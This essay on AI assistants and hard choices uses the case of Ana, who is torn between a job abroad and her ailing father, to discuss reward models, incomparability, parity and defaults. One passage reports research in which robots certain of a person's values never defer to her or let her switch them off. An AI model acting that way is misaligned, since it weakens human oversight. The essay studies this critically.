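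Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why a person should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The objection is convincing in small cases. If you order the salad, you needn't regret not ordering the soup, even though its low price was a reason to. In Ana's case, Frankfurt can supply part of the missing step. He says that nothing can be an equivalent substitute for what a person loves, so successful research won't replace her evenings with her father the way one five-pound note replaces another. If her choice was open, no fact made her reason to go weightier, so her reason to stay was never defeated.

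Moral remainders are a stronger objection to some resolutions than to others. If Ana resolved the conflict by no longer valuing time with her father, she would have nothing left to regret. But if she gave her work a weight of 0.6 and her father 0.4, she could still regret losing time with him. So someone could accept everything Williams says about regret and still insist that Ana settle on a weight.

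### What has to be coherent

One argument for insisting on coherence is that the theory can't give Ana any answers without it. On Schwartz and Velasco's stricter definition, a person whose plans contradict each other ought to do everything and ought not to do anything. If Ana's reasons are whatever follows from her standpoint, it seems she has to remove the contradiction before anything useful can follow.

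That is true of her verdicts and her plans. She can't have conclusive reason both to go and to stay, and she can't carry out a plan to do both. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink 2023) lists contradictory intentions and circular preferences among the standard examples of irrationality. Feldman and Hazlett cite Michael Bratman's explanation that contradictory intentions are a problem because intentions are there to coordinate what a person does. If Ana signs the employer's contract and also promises to drive her father to the hospital every Tuesday, she will let somebody down.

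As Feldman and Hazlett point out, a person can be ambivalent without having contradictory intentions. Ana can give up both of her verdicts, keep both values and follow a single plan. The theory can still give her the answers that are the same under every resolution, such as that she should repay her sister. The resolutions differ on whether she should go, but adopting one of them wouldn't uncover an answer that already existed. She also needs some consistency over time, so that a series of swaps doesn't leave her in a worse post. She can get enough by remembering which options she has turned down.

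Even with beliefs, consistency can require giving up too much. Philosophers discuss an author who believes every statement in her book but also believes, sensibly, that at least one of them is wrong. She could become consistent by dropping her belief that the book contains an error or by giving up most of what she knows about her subject, but neither would be an improvement. In *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, Johnston (2022) argues that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than to force the whole set to be consistent.

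In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks why coherence should be able to eliminate a person's other values, when it could be just one value among them. He suspects there is more to say for giving it priority, but doesn't say it there. Street could answer that some coherence is part of valuing itself, since a person who knowingly makes contradictory judgments isn't really judging. That answer applies to Ana's two verdicts, but not to her two values, which don't contradict each other.

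A more practical argument for coherence is that incoherence can make people worse off by their own standards. For example, the lecturer who paid the dean for a series of contract swaps that left him with his original contract had a good reason to change his preferences. But this reason applies only where incoherence would defeat a person's own aims, and Ana can avoid such losses without ranking her work against her father. If she likes her values to be tidy, she can weigh that preference against the others, though it would be strange if it mattered more to her than her father.

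People probably should give up some desires. Harriet, a character in Carlsmith's essay, wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. He asks why the second desire should take priority, given that both are only desires. Frankfurt's view suggests that it should because Harriet disowns the first. That reason doesn't apply to Ana, who disowns neither of her desires.

### What preserving a conflict requires of an AI

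Suppose an AI system manages Ana's calendar and answers some of her messages. To act for her, it needs a model of her values. The simplest model would assign a single weight to her work. If any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is consistent with her standpoint, the obvious choice is the midpoint, 0.5.

With the scores used earlier, the slightly better post would then beat staying by 6.25 to 6.0, and the system might accept it on her behalf. But a weight of 0.45 fits her values just as well, and it favors staying. The average also depends on what the system averages, as the original post shows:

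| What the system averages | Resulting weight on work | Original post | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on work | 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Ratio of work's weight to her father's | 0.52 | 6.12 | 5.88 |
| Ratio of her father's weight to work's | 0.48 | 5.88 | 6.12 |

Both ratios range from two-thirds to one and a half, so both have a midpoint of about 1.08, but one midpoint favors going and the other staying. Whether Ana emigrated could therefore depend on which value a programmer happened to use as the numerator.

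To preserve the conflict, the system should store both values and the range of weights that Ana's standpoint allows. When it acts without asking her, it should rely only on verdicts that hold across that whole range. For example, it could schedule the repayments to her sister, or decline an offer of the ordinary post once the better one was available. It shouldn't accept or refuse the better post for her.

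The system should also be careful about what it infers from Ana's choices. If she takes the post, her choice shows only what she decided to do, not that her father matters less to her than her work. A system that treats every choice as a ranking might stop looking for cheap flights home, or let colleagues book the evenings when she phones him. If she tells the system that she has committed herself to putting her work first, it has better grounds for changing its model of her, though she may still want those phone calls.

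The system shouldn't press a person to be consistent about what she values. It should tell her if she has agreed to be in two places at once on Tuesday, because that is a flaw in her plan, and remind her if she has forgotten a promise. But if it keeps pointing out that she put family first last week and work first today, it treats her ambivalence as an error. Pressing her might also change her values, since even choosing between two holiday destinations can shift how much people like them.

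### The costs of preserving it

One risk of leaving a conflict unresolved is paralysis. Feldman and Hazlett are right that an ambivalent person can still act, if necessary by flipping a coin, but a system that returns every open choice to Ana could leave her with more decisions than she can manage. The system can gain some time by keeping her options reversible, but she will still lose the post if she says nothing before the employer's deadline.

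Leaving the conflict unresolved can also make the system's service inconsistent. If it acted on whichever value Ana had mentioned most recently, it might cancel a visit to her father on Monday and a meeting with the employer on Tuesday. Feldman and Hazlett consider similar behaviour in Sergio, who is affectionate towards his boyfriend David one day and spurns him the next. They suggest that this is more of a problem for David than for Sergio. Even if they are right, that doesn't excuse an assistant whose mistakes would leave Ana's father waiting for a visit. Once Ana has chosen a plan, the system should follow it until she changes it, even while its model of her keeps both values.

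Preserving the conflict can also fail someone who wants it to end. Ana may find it exhausting to be torn, and Feldman and Hazlett allow that wholeheartedness would be better for a person who has made it a goal. Their defence of ambivalence is therefore no reason to refuse to help her. The system could help her learn more about what each life would involve, as Frankfurt recommends, or help her keep a commitment she has made. If it continued to raise the case for the other side after she asked it to stop, it would be keeping her ambivalent against her will.

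## How an AI system can recognise an open choice and present it

An assistant has to recognise Ana's open choices to leave them to her, and the usual way of teaching AI systems what people want makes this hard to learn. Developers show someone two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. Then they adjust the language model to produce answers that score well.

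Suppose the two answers are a letter accepting the post and a letter declining it. If Ana has to pick one, the data will show which she picked, but not that she was torn. The reward model then has to score one letter higher or score both the same. Both scorings would be inaccurate, because neither option is better for her and they aren't exactly tied.

### Conflict and indifference

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that forced comparisons hide the difference between conflict and indifference. A person is in conflict if she has strong reasons on both sides, as when a runaway trolley will kill either her mother or a thousand strangers. She is indifferent if she has no real reason on either side, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In both cases she may answer more or less at random.

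Flanigan and Si's model keeps the evidence for each option separate. With the earlier scores and a weight of 0.5 on work, the original post beats staying by 6 points for Ana's work, which gives 3 points of evidence for going. Staying beats the post by 6 points for her father, which gives 3 points of evidence for staying. Two identical tins of soup have 0 points on each side. A standard reward model uses only the difference between the two sides, which is 0 in both cases, so it treats Ana's choice and the choice between tins the same way. Flanigan and Si's model counts a person as decided only if the evidence passes certain thresholds. If the thresholds are zero, nobody is undecided and the model becomes the standard one.

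This distinguishes Ana from a shopper, but it doesn't prove that her choice is open. The model gives every priority an exact weight, so it also counts someone as conflicted if her weights are settled but closely balanced.

Comparisons of single cases can also miss values that concern a pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si imagine someone who wants a rule for assigning two things, one at a time, to either of two people, one of whom is her relative. She cares a great deal about an equal split and slightly about favouring her family. Her concern for equality doesn't determine who should get either thing, because that depends on who gets the other. Her answers therefore reflect only her slight preference for her family, and a system that learns from them will give both things to her relative. Flanigan and Si prove that no system could work out from such comparisons alone how much she cares about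 equality. Similarly, if Ana wants to neglect neither her work nor her father over a year, an assistant that asked her every Monday which should come first that week might never find this out.

### How a rational person can look erratic

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies how forced choices affect how readily a system asks for help. In its game, a robot tries to do what is best by a person's values but must learn them from her choices. When the robot finds a possible improvement, it can make the change, do nothing or defer to her. If it defers, she can approve the change or switch the robot off.

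If a person always picks the better option, a robot never does worse by deferring to her. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of her values will never defer, because deferring only gives her a chance to choose wrongly. A robot that is unsure of her values may still do better by deferring. In 1,000 simulated games, robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred.

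Now suppose that she judges options by two utilities, which are numerical measures of how good each option is, and that neither option wins on both. If she has to choose anyway, Benavoli and colleagues assume that she combines the utilities using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. The probability that she picks *x* over *y* is then roughly

Φ( [*t*Δ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *t*)Δ<sub>2</sub>] / [*τ* |Δ<sub>1</sub> − Δ<sub>2</sub>|] )

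Here Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> are *x*'s advantages over *y* on the two utilities, *t* is her average weight on the first, and *τ* is how much that weight typically varies. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

Suppose Ana's weight on work averages 0.5 and typically varies by 0.05. By this formula, she would pick the slightly better post over staying about 66% of the time, and over the original post practically every time. She makes no mistakes, but a robot that assumes she has one fixed set of weights will treat her choices as careless whenever her values conflict. If it is also certain of those weights, it will never defer to her, even where her answer matters most.

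Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people keep both options and having the robot learn several utilities. In their example, one option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on a person's two utilities and another scores 9.1 and 8.88. She keeps both because each is better on one utility. She rejects a third, which scores 7.25 and 1.79, because the first beats it on both. From 100 choices of this kind, their program recovered the two utilities, apart from their scale. They also prove that once the robot allows for incomparable options, acting alone is never clearly better than deferring to a rational person.

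They conclude that the current way of collecting preferences is "flawed from the start". Their theorem supports the narrower claim that forced choices do harm when the person's weights vary and the robot is certain of them. A robot that is unsure of the weights may still defer, even if it mistakes the person's wavering for error. A person who makes herself answer consistently will mislead the robot in a different way, because she will look decided instead of erratic.

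What the utilities represent also matters. If Ana's are "work" and "father", every conflict between the two will look undecidable, even the choice between a slightly nicer office and staying near her father. Her assistant would do better to use as utilities each option's totals at the two ends of her admissible range, where the weight on work is 0.4 and 0.6. The gap between two options' totals changes linearly with the weight, so an option that beats another at both ends beats it everywhere in between.

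### Letting people answer that they can't decide

The obvious remedy is to add a third button, and some evidence suggests that people would use it. Flanigan and Si analysed transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. Flanigan and Si also cite kidney-allocation experiments in which participants often chose an explicit "undecided" option when they had one.

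They then ran simulations with 40 different sets of priorities. In each, a system tried to learn how much a simulated person cared about five features of candidates for a benefit by asking which of two candidates should receive it. When simulated people hid their indecision by answering randomly or with a bias, the system learned less accurately, with a large loss on some measures and a modest one on others. When they could report conflict or indifference, the system needed considerably fewer questions, and even a general "can't decide" answer helped. But the simulated people gave each feature an exact weight, and in most runs the system knew how closely balanced a choice had to be before they would report indecision. The simulations show that the third button can provide useful information, but they don't show that real people would use it accurately.

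Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that people would distinguish incomparable options from equal ones and from ones they don't know enough about, which Wang thinks takes careful conceptual work. A small group of trained experts might manage it, but they wouldn't represent everyone else. The simulations partly answer this concern, since they suggest that people's reports can be useful even without these distinctions. The assistant can follow up with a reminder, new information or a slightly better option, and see what changes.

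### Why an optimiser misses hard choices

Wang's main argument is that current AI agents can't identify or resolve hard choices, meaning choices where neither option is better and the two aren't equal. Wang calls these failings the Identification Problem and the Resolution Problem. People can identify hard choices, and can often resolve them by deliberating until they prefer one option.

Many agents with several objectives combine them into one score. The planning software in a self-driving car adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably, without claiming that the weights are ethically correct. Such an agent always finds either one best option or a tie.

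Other agents list every Pareto optimal option, meaning one that no alternative improves on in some respect without being worse in another. Researchers used this method to compare policies for allocating donated livers. They simulated hundreds of policies and recorded the deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access under each. They then eliminated the policies that weren't Pareto optimal and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

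Presenting the Pareto optimal options resembles presenting an open choice, but Wang points out that a Pareto optimal option can still be clearly worse than another. If one objective is to prevent the Holocaust and another is to eat cake, eating a piece of cake is Pareto optimal because it is the only option that involves cake. The method also can't distinguish a hard choice from a tie. Measuring an agent's uncertainty doesn't help either, because an agent that gives two actions a 50% probability each may lack information, or the options may be equal or incomparable.

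A language model can tell Ana that her choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is only playing the part of someone making a decision, and that no study has shown that language models can distinguish incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones. The first point is relevant to whether the model itself faces a hard choice, but Ana only needs the model to classify her choice correctly.

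The earlier scores can be used to test whether a system's label tracks Ana's values. Suppose the employer offers more and more flights home, so that the original post's score for her father rises from 3. If the weight on work can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the choice between going and staying remains open until that score reaches 5. Above 5, going wins on every admissible weighting. A system that tracks Ana's values should therefore call the choice open at 4 and settled at 6, whereas one that has only learned that people agonise over careers and ageing parents would call it open at both scores.

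### Wang's three alignment problems

Wang thinks that failing to identify hard choices causes three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. The most important is *blockage*. Suppose all experts in ethics agreed, without any uncertainty, on which values an agent should follow, and also agreed that no exact weighting of those values was correct. An agent that needs exact weights still couldn't do what the experts wanted. An assistant has the same problem if it sets the weight on Ana's work at 0.5 because it needs some number.

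The second problem is *untrustworthiness*. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between his mother and the Free French, we would think something was wrong with him. Wang expects people to be similarly suspicious of an agent that never finds a choice hard. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a developer could remove the suspicion by making the agent sound hesitant, without improving its decisions.

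*Unreliability* concerns learning from what people choose. Wang might choose Lisbon over Barcelona out of a clear preference, arbitrarily, or after deliberation turned a hard choice into a preference, and the record would look the same in all three cases. Flanigan and Si's results support this worry but also suggest that better questions would reduce it.

Wang doesn't think it is wrong in itself for AI agents to differ from people. Ordinary software can't recognise hard choices either, and people have long let it make decisions for them. But AI agents make a wider range of decisions with less supervision.

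Wang argues that making the agent stop and ask a person isn't a sufficient safeguard, because a self-driving car might face many hard choices about risk on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Similar problems arise in automated trading and in some medical and military uses. Stopping to ask is more practical when decisions are rare and slow, as Ana's is. Even then, the agent has to recognise that a choice is hard before it can refer it to her.

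### A panel of scorers

Wang's proposed remedy draws on an analogy from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. An agent could likewise contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as settled only if all of them agree. Ana's assistant might use five:

| Weight on work | Slightly better post | Staying | Winner |
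|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.60 | 6.60 | Staying |
| 0.45 | 5.93 | 6.30 | Staying |
| 0.50 | 6.25 | 6.00 | Better post |
| 0.55 | 6.58 | 5.70 | Better post |
| 0.60 | 6.90 | 5.40 | Better post |

A majority vote would send Ana abroad by three to two. Under Wang's rule, the disagreement shows that the choice is hard, so the assistant should ask Ana. Another small rise in salary wouldn't make the five agree, so the panel also gives the right result when one option improves slightly.

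Wang presents this only as a concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Choosing the panel may be the hardest part. If all the weights were between 0.5 and 0.6, every scorer would choose the post, so the result is only as reliable as the assistant's evidence about which weights Ana's judgments rule out.

The scorers could also disagree because the assistant doesn't know Ana well. Engineers often use a range of weights when they are unsure which is right, whereas in Wang's proposal no single weighting is right. The assistant can't distinguish these two kinds of disagreement from the scores alone, so it has to ask Ana more questions and see whether the disagreement shrinks. If it does, the assistant was partly ignorant of her values. If it persists after she has told the assistant everything she can, her choice is probably open.

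The Identification Problem seems to come from using a single set of weights rather than from optimisation itself, since each member of the panel is also an optimiser. The program that Benavoli and colleagues built already learns more than one utility from people's choices, so engineers may be closer to solving this problem than Wang suggests.

### Chang's Parity Framework

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes a more thorough redesign. She thinks current AI design makes two mistakes about values. One is to assume that something measurable can stand in for a value in almost any circumstances. Amazon wanted recruitment software that would find the best candidates, but the software looked for people like those the company had already hired, who were mostly men. It marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, being captain of a women's chess club. Another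 program predicted medical costs to find patients who needed extra care. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because Black patients tend to receive less care than equally sick white patients.

The other mistake is to assume that two options can't be rationally compared unless one is better or they are equal. Chang's framework adds parity as a fourth relation, so a program can recommend either option, recommend a coin toss or report that the choice is hard.

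To avoid the first mistake, she wants programs to work directly with evaluations. For example, a hiring program would use an expert's judgment that a candidate is productive instead of the candidate's university. It could also use social media posts as evidence for such evaluations, as long as it didn't rank candidates by the posts themselves. This is an improvement if the evaluations are good. But an expert's view of who is productive may contain the same prejudice as a company's hiring records, in which case the bias enters at an earlier stage.

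Chang also wants "small ai", meaning a separate program for each group of choices in which the same things matter. A factory and a philosophy department need different hiring programs because they look for different qualities in applicants. Similarly, how Ana weighs work against family when planning a weekend may not show how she would weigh them when deciding whether to emigrate.

When a program reports a hard choice, people make the decision. In Chang's example, a hiring committee must choose between Arun, who is more productive, and Bing, who is a more creative team member. If the committee commits itself to productivity, the program makes the smallest change to the weight of productivity that puts Arun first without changing its earlier rankings. It then applies the new weight to later candidates. If the committee drifts into choosing Arun without making that commitment, the program records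 the choice but still treats the comparison as hard.

Suppose Ana commits to her father when she is choosing between staying and the slightly better post. The smallest change that makes staying win is to lower the top of her range for the weight on work from 0.6 to just under 0.48. If the second laboratory then makes its offer, which beats staying only when that weight is above about 0.485, the assistant can decline on her behalf. But if she had stayed without making a commitment, her range would still run up to 0.6, and declining would take an open choice away from her. The assistant can't tell whether she made a commitment just from seeing that she stayed, so it has to ask.

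A project at Oxford is turning the framework into software. Chang leads the one-year project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, using simplified "toy" models, according to the Faculty of Law's description, *The Parity Model*. The British government's AI Security Institute lists it among the research it funds. One strand concerns recruitment, and another is a prototype app in which a person describes a choice. The app judges whether the choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks the person which commitments they could make to resolve it. Neither Chang's draft nor the faculty's description reports a test of whether these tools flag the right choices, and Chang expects many difficulties in building them.

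Wang criticises Chang for not specifying in her earlier work which kind of AI she means, and for defining hard choices in terms of reasons, which no current AI system responds to. The Oxford prototypes partly address the first criticism. The second matters little if the system only has to recognise a hard choice and leave it to a person.

### Whether a machine can commit for someone

Chang argues that a machine can't commit on anyone's behalf, which is one objection to leaving open choices to AI. In an example from her draft, a hiring committee falsely tells its program that it has committed to productivity. The program will then treat some hard choices as easy and some easy ones as hard, because its weights no longer match what the committee values.

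Wang's Resolution Problem is about machines committing for themselves. To resolve a hard choice, an agent would have to deliberate and revise its own objectives, roughly as a person reconsiders her priorities. Wang says no known technology allows this. Some programs can modify their own reward models, but they do so under higher-level rules that people designed.

Even if an AI agent could resolve hard choices itself, its objectives might drift away from human ones and become harder to interpret. But Wang notes that a person can't always answer in time and that picking at random is sometimes inappropriate. We may also need agents that resolve hard choices if we want to hold them accountable for those choices, since an agent that picks at random is less answerable for the result.

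None of this would help Ana. If her assistant committed itself to her father's welfare, that would change the assistant's objectives but not her standpoint or, on a Humean view, her reasons.

An AI system can still help Ana make the commitment herself. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI can help people create new reasons in hard choices, even though it can't tell them which option is rational when the options' values don't determine this. Villiger also compares talking to a language model with talking to a friend or a coach, because the conversation can prompt people to think of things they would otherwise have missed. The system might ask Ana what she would tell her father if she left, or her colleagues if she stayed. But the more its questions favour one side, the harder it will be to say that the commitment was hers.

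### Why not simply pick for her

Even if both going and staying are permissible for Ana, an assistant has reason to leave the choice to her. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 profile, the interviewer suggests to Chang that an AI system that made hard choices for people would still get most decisions right. She compares the system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. A Humean has a similar reason to object, because what Ana does now will affect what she values later.

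The problem grows if one system advises millions of people. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared people's answers with those of leading AI models in scenarios where two values conflict. The comparison counted only answers that stayed the same when the two values swapped places, which left 1,210 to 1,461 people per scenario. In scenarios where most of the models' answers matched the human majority, 52% to 74% of people gave the majority answer, compared with 87% to 99% of the models' answers. In some other scenarios, most of the models' answers went against the human majority.

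When people split 60 to 40 on a scenario, it may not be an open choice for any of them, since each may have settled values. But if a system resolved open choices according to its own leanings, it could push nearly everyone who was torn toward the same option.

### Which options to list

The assistant also influences Ana's choice by deciding which options she sees. It should include possibilities she may not have thought of, such as her father moving with her. Villiger notes that AI systems can find options and consequences that people have overlooked. The assistant can leave out options that lose under every admissible weighting, such as giving up both her work and her father, or taking the original post when the better one is available. It should still show her the split year, which the earlier scores ruled out only narrowly.

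*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) gives some evidence that shorter lists can help. Participants played a game about controlling wildfires while an AI system limited the actions they could choose from. With the best amount of narrowing, they scored 29.65% more on average than people playing alone and 2.31% more than the AI agent alone. But the game had a score, so the researchers could check that narrowing removed mostly bad actions. Nobody can check this for Ana's open choice, because none of her remaining options is the correct answer. If an assistant removed one to simplify her decision, it would be making part of that decision for her.

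*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models became worse at selecting the right candidate as the number of candidates grew, and that they favoured those near the start. Dividing the candidates into groups and repeating the comparison in different orders made the models considerably more reliable. An assistant choosing which of fifty jobs to show Ana should therefore compare them in several orders, or she may see some only because they were listed first.

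### Order, wording and false balance

People's answers can also depend on the order of the options. Some participants in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* changed their choice when the two values swapped places. The paper interprets this as near-indifference, but a person painfully torn between the values might do the same. An assistant could easily check for this by asking Ana again a few days later with the options reversed. If her answer changes, the assistant shouldn't treat either answer as a settled preference.

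The wording can also favour one option. "Take the post or stay with your father" mentions what she would gain from each, whereas "take the post or give up your career" makes staying sound like a loss. A fairer description would explain, in similar detail, how each option would affect her work and her father.

The assistant should also explain why it is asking. Telling her "These are equally good" would be wrong, because an exact tie would give her little reason to think further. "I don't know you well enough to say" would be right if more information about her could settle the matter, but misleading if the choice is open. If it is open, the assistant could say that, as far as it can tell, her values support both options. It could also mention what would change this, such as more flights home or a promise she had forgotten.

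Presenting two sides can mislead when only one is justified. If the employer pays for enough flights home, going is Ana's better choice on every admissible weighting, and listing the pros and cons as though they balanced would hide that. The assistant also shouldn't give a hopeful guess about her father's health the same weight as a medical fact. Developers who want to avoid blame for bad advice are tempted to have their systems call choices open, so tests should count how often a system calls a settled choice open, as well as how often it treats an open choice as settled.

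### Advice and the burden of choosing

Even after presenting the options fairly, the assistant could influence Ana by adding that it would stay if it were her. Villiger cites studies by Ikeda (2024) and by Krügel and colleagues (2023) as preliminary evidence that ChatGPT's advice can be as influential as a human expert's. Such influence may be useful when a person doesn't know the relevant facts. But an open choice has no correct answer, so a recommendation can't make Ana's decision more accurate. If she asks what the assistant would do, it can answer, but it should make clear that her values don't favour that answer over the alternative.

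Repeated recommendations may also change what people like. Villiger describes how a streaming service could make its predictions more accurate by recommending one type of film until viewers came to like it. An assistant that kept showing Ana jobs abroad could shift her values in the same way, then cite her growing interest as evidence that it had understood her all along. To guard against this, it could compare her new answers with what she said before the recommendations began.

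Asking has drawbacks too. In one of the interviews that Flanigan and Si analysed, a participant had to choose between a patient with a dependant who would live 10 more years and a patient without dependants who would live 20. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Chang accepts that her framework would be too slow for some uses, but she thinks AI should not decide alone in a field full of hard choices. That is reasonable for hiring and prison sentences, but less convincing for a personal assistant, which may face dozens of small open choices in a week. Ana might welcome a question about emigrating but resent being asked which of two trains to take to see her father.

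## Defaults for a person who has not chosen

Suppose the employer has offered the slightly better post and wants an answer by noon on Friday. On Thursday afternoon, Ana's father is rushed to hospital, and she turns off her phone to sit with him, so her assistant can't reach her. If it does nothing, the offer lapses and she stays, just as if it had declined.

A default is what happens to a person, or is done for them, if they make no choice. The employer set the default here by treating silence as a refusal. Some landlords do the opposite and renew a lease unless the tenant objects. Since Ana's values don't determine whether going or staying is better, the assistant needs a way to judge defaults without knowing which is better. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem most closely, because employers and governments set defaults for millions of people's pensions and health insurance.

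### Better off by their own judgment

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend "nudges", which steer people towards an option without removing the others. They hold that a nudge meant to help people should make them better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) explains this test with examples. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, so his doctor sends him reminders, and he is glad of them. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet help him stop. Both men wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

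Mary has no prior view about health insurance. If her default is the Bronze plan, which is cheap and covers less, she prefers Bronze and never switches. If the default is instead the expensive Gold plan, she prefers Gold. Sunstein accepts that both defaults pass the test, because the default produces Mary's preference.

Ana could easily be like Mary. Choices can reshape values, and living with a result probably can too, so she might be content in a year whether the assistant accepted or declined. The assistant could then justify either choice by saying that she'll be grateful later.

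The test still rules out some defaults. Sunstein imagines Gretchen, who starts eating salad when her employer moves it to the front of the cafeteria. If she didn't like the salad, the new layout would fail the test. A default that left Ana with neither her work nor her time with her father would presumably fail too.

When several defaults pass, Sunstein suggests measuring people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people usually pick when they choose for themselves. The second method is sensible for insurance, which most people buy for similar reasons, but it doesn't help much with Ana. If 70% of scientists with ailing parents went abroad, that would be evidence about those scientists' values rather than hers. Whoever measures welfare has to decide how much a satisfying career counts against time with a parent, and Ana's values leave that question open.

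### The search for an inner chooser

The assistant might instead try to work out what Ana would choose if she reasoned perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell of ignorance, inattention and weak will. The approach assumes that an adviser who could see past the shell would find a complete and consistent set of preferences. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think such a set exists.

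Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows precisely how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if his reasoning doesn't lead him from those facts to a ranking, he breaks no rule of reason by taking whatever is in front, as Joe does. Someone could insist that a rational person must rank everything, in which case SuperReasoner could make up a ranking. Infante and colleagues reply that an invented ranking would tell us almost nothing about what Joe already prefers.

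Likewise, a perfectly rational version of Ana might set the weight on her work at 0.45 or at 0.55, but the real Ana has no hidden weight for the assistant to find.

The mistake matters most when the person can't object. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors treating an unconscious patient when they have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor would fit a psychological model to the answers, use it to remove biases, and act on the preferences that remain. That seems reasonable if the answers are inconsistent because the patient misjudged some probabilities. But if the patient was torn between a longer life and a less painful one, the corrected model will produce a preference the patient never had.

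Some comparisons hold despite the criticism. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making a mistake. Ana's preference for the better post over the original one is just as secure. A good method would keep comparisons like these without making up the missing ones.

### Ranking options by what a person never chooses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a method of this kind. They describe each situation by a menu *X* of available options and a circumstance *d*, which is something that may affect the choice but that an adviser wouldn't count as a reason, such as the order of the options. *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then *x* is better than *y*, written *x* P∗ *y*, under the following condition:

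*x* P∗ *y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any situation (*X*, *d*) in which both *x* and *y* are available.

In other words, *x* is better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. Suppose Ana's choices depend on how she spent the previous week:

| Available options | After a week at the laboratory | After a week with her father |
|---|---|---|
| Better post, original post | Better post | Better post |
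| Better post, staying | Better post | Staying |
| Original post, staying | Original post | Staying |
| All three | Better post | Staying |

She never chooses the original post when the better one is available, so the better post ranks above it. But she sometimes chooses staying over each post and sometimes the reverse, so the method doesn't rank staying against either. Bernheim and Rangel advise the planner to respect people's choices where they give clear guidance, and "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

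They prove that improvements under P∗ never form a cycle, so an adviser who follows them can't lead Ana through a series of "better" options back to where she began. They also show that any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices makes fewer distinctions than P∗. If she has a complete ranking in each circumstance, and every menu can occur in every circumstance, *x* P∗ *y* holds exactly when all her rankings put *x* above *y*. So if we treat each admissible weighting as a circumstance, P∗ gives the verdicts on pairs of options that all the weightings agree on.

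The method can also keep an option that the person never takes from a given menu. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. They think strawberry may still be best for the shopper when all thirty are on offer. For the same reason, P∗ allows Ana to split the year, as Sen's rule does.

One careless choice can remove a verdict. If Ana once said at three in the morning that she would give up both her work and her father, then "neither" would no longer rank below the other options. Bernheim and Rangel allow an adviser to disregard choices made in confusion, but want each exclusion explicitly justified. Deciding what counts as confusion requires a judgment about Ana that can't be based on her choices alone. An assistant would also have to predict most of the table, because few people get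 the same job offer repeatedly in different moods.

### When to make people choose

If no option is clearly best, it seems natural to make the person decide. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, study when that is a good policy. In their model, a person facing a default *d* picks the option *x* that maximises

*u*(*x*) − *γ*, if *x* is not the default, or *u*(*x*), if it is.

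Here *u*(*x*) is how good the option is for the person. People choose as if opting out of the default lowered their welfare by *γ*, the "as-if cost", but some of that loss may be an illusion. Filling in a form takes real effort, for example, whereas an irrational attachment to the status quo may not make switching any worse. The person's welfare after opting out is therefore *u*(*x*) − *πγ*, where *π* is the share of *γ* that is real. We can infer *u* and *γ* from people's choices, but not *π*.

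Suppose the best pension plan for an employee is worth $500 more to her than the default, but she keeps the default because she acts as if switching costs $2,000. If only 5% of that cost is real, making her choose costs her $100 and gains her $500. If half of it is real, she loses $1,000 for the same gain. Goldin and Reck prove that forcing people to choose is the best policy if the real share is low enough for everyone, and the worst if it is high enough for everyone. In the second case, under some further assumptions about how preferences vary, the best default is the one that the fewest people opt out of.

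Goldin and Reck apply the model to a firm whose employees could save part of their pay in a retirement account. They estimate that the average as-if cost was $2,028 for someone on the median salary of $40,000. Making employees choose was best if less than 8% of this cost, or about $162, was real. Otherwise the best default was to save 6% of pay, the rate at which employees received the firm's full matching contribution. An employee takes more than eight hours to earn $162 at $19 an hour, and Goldin and Reck suspect that choosing a savings rate takes less time than that, which favours making employees choose.

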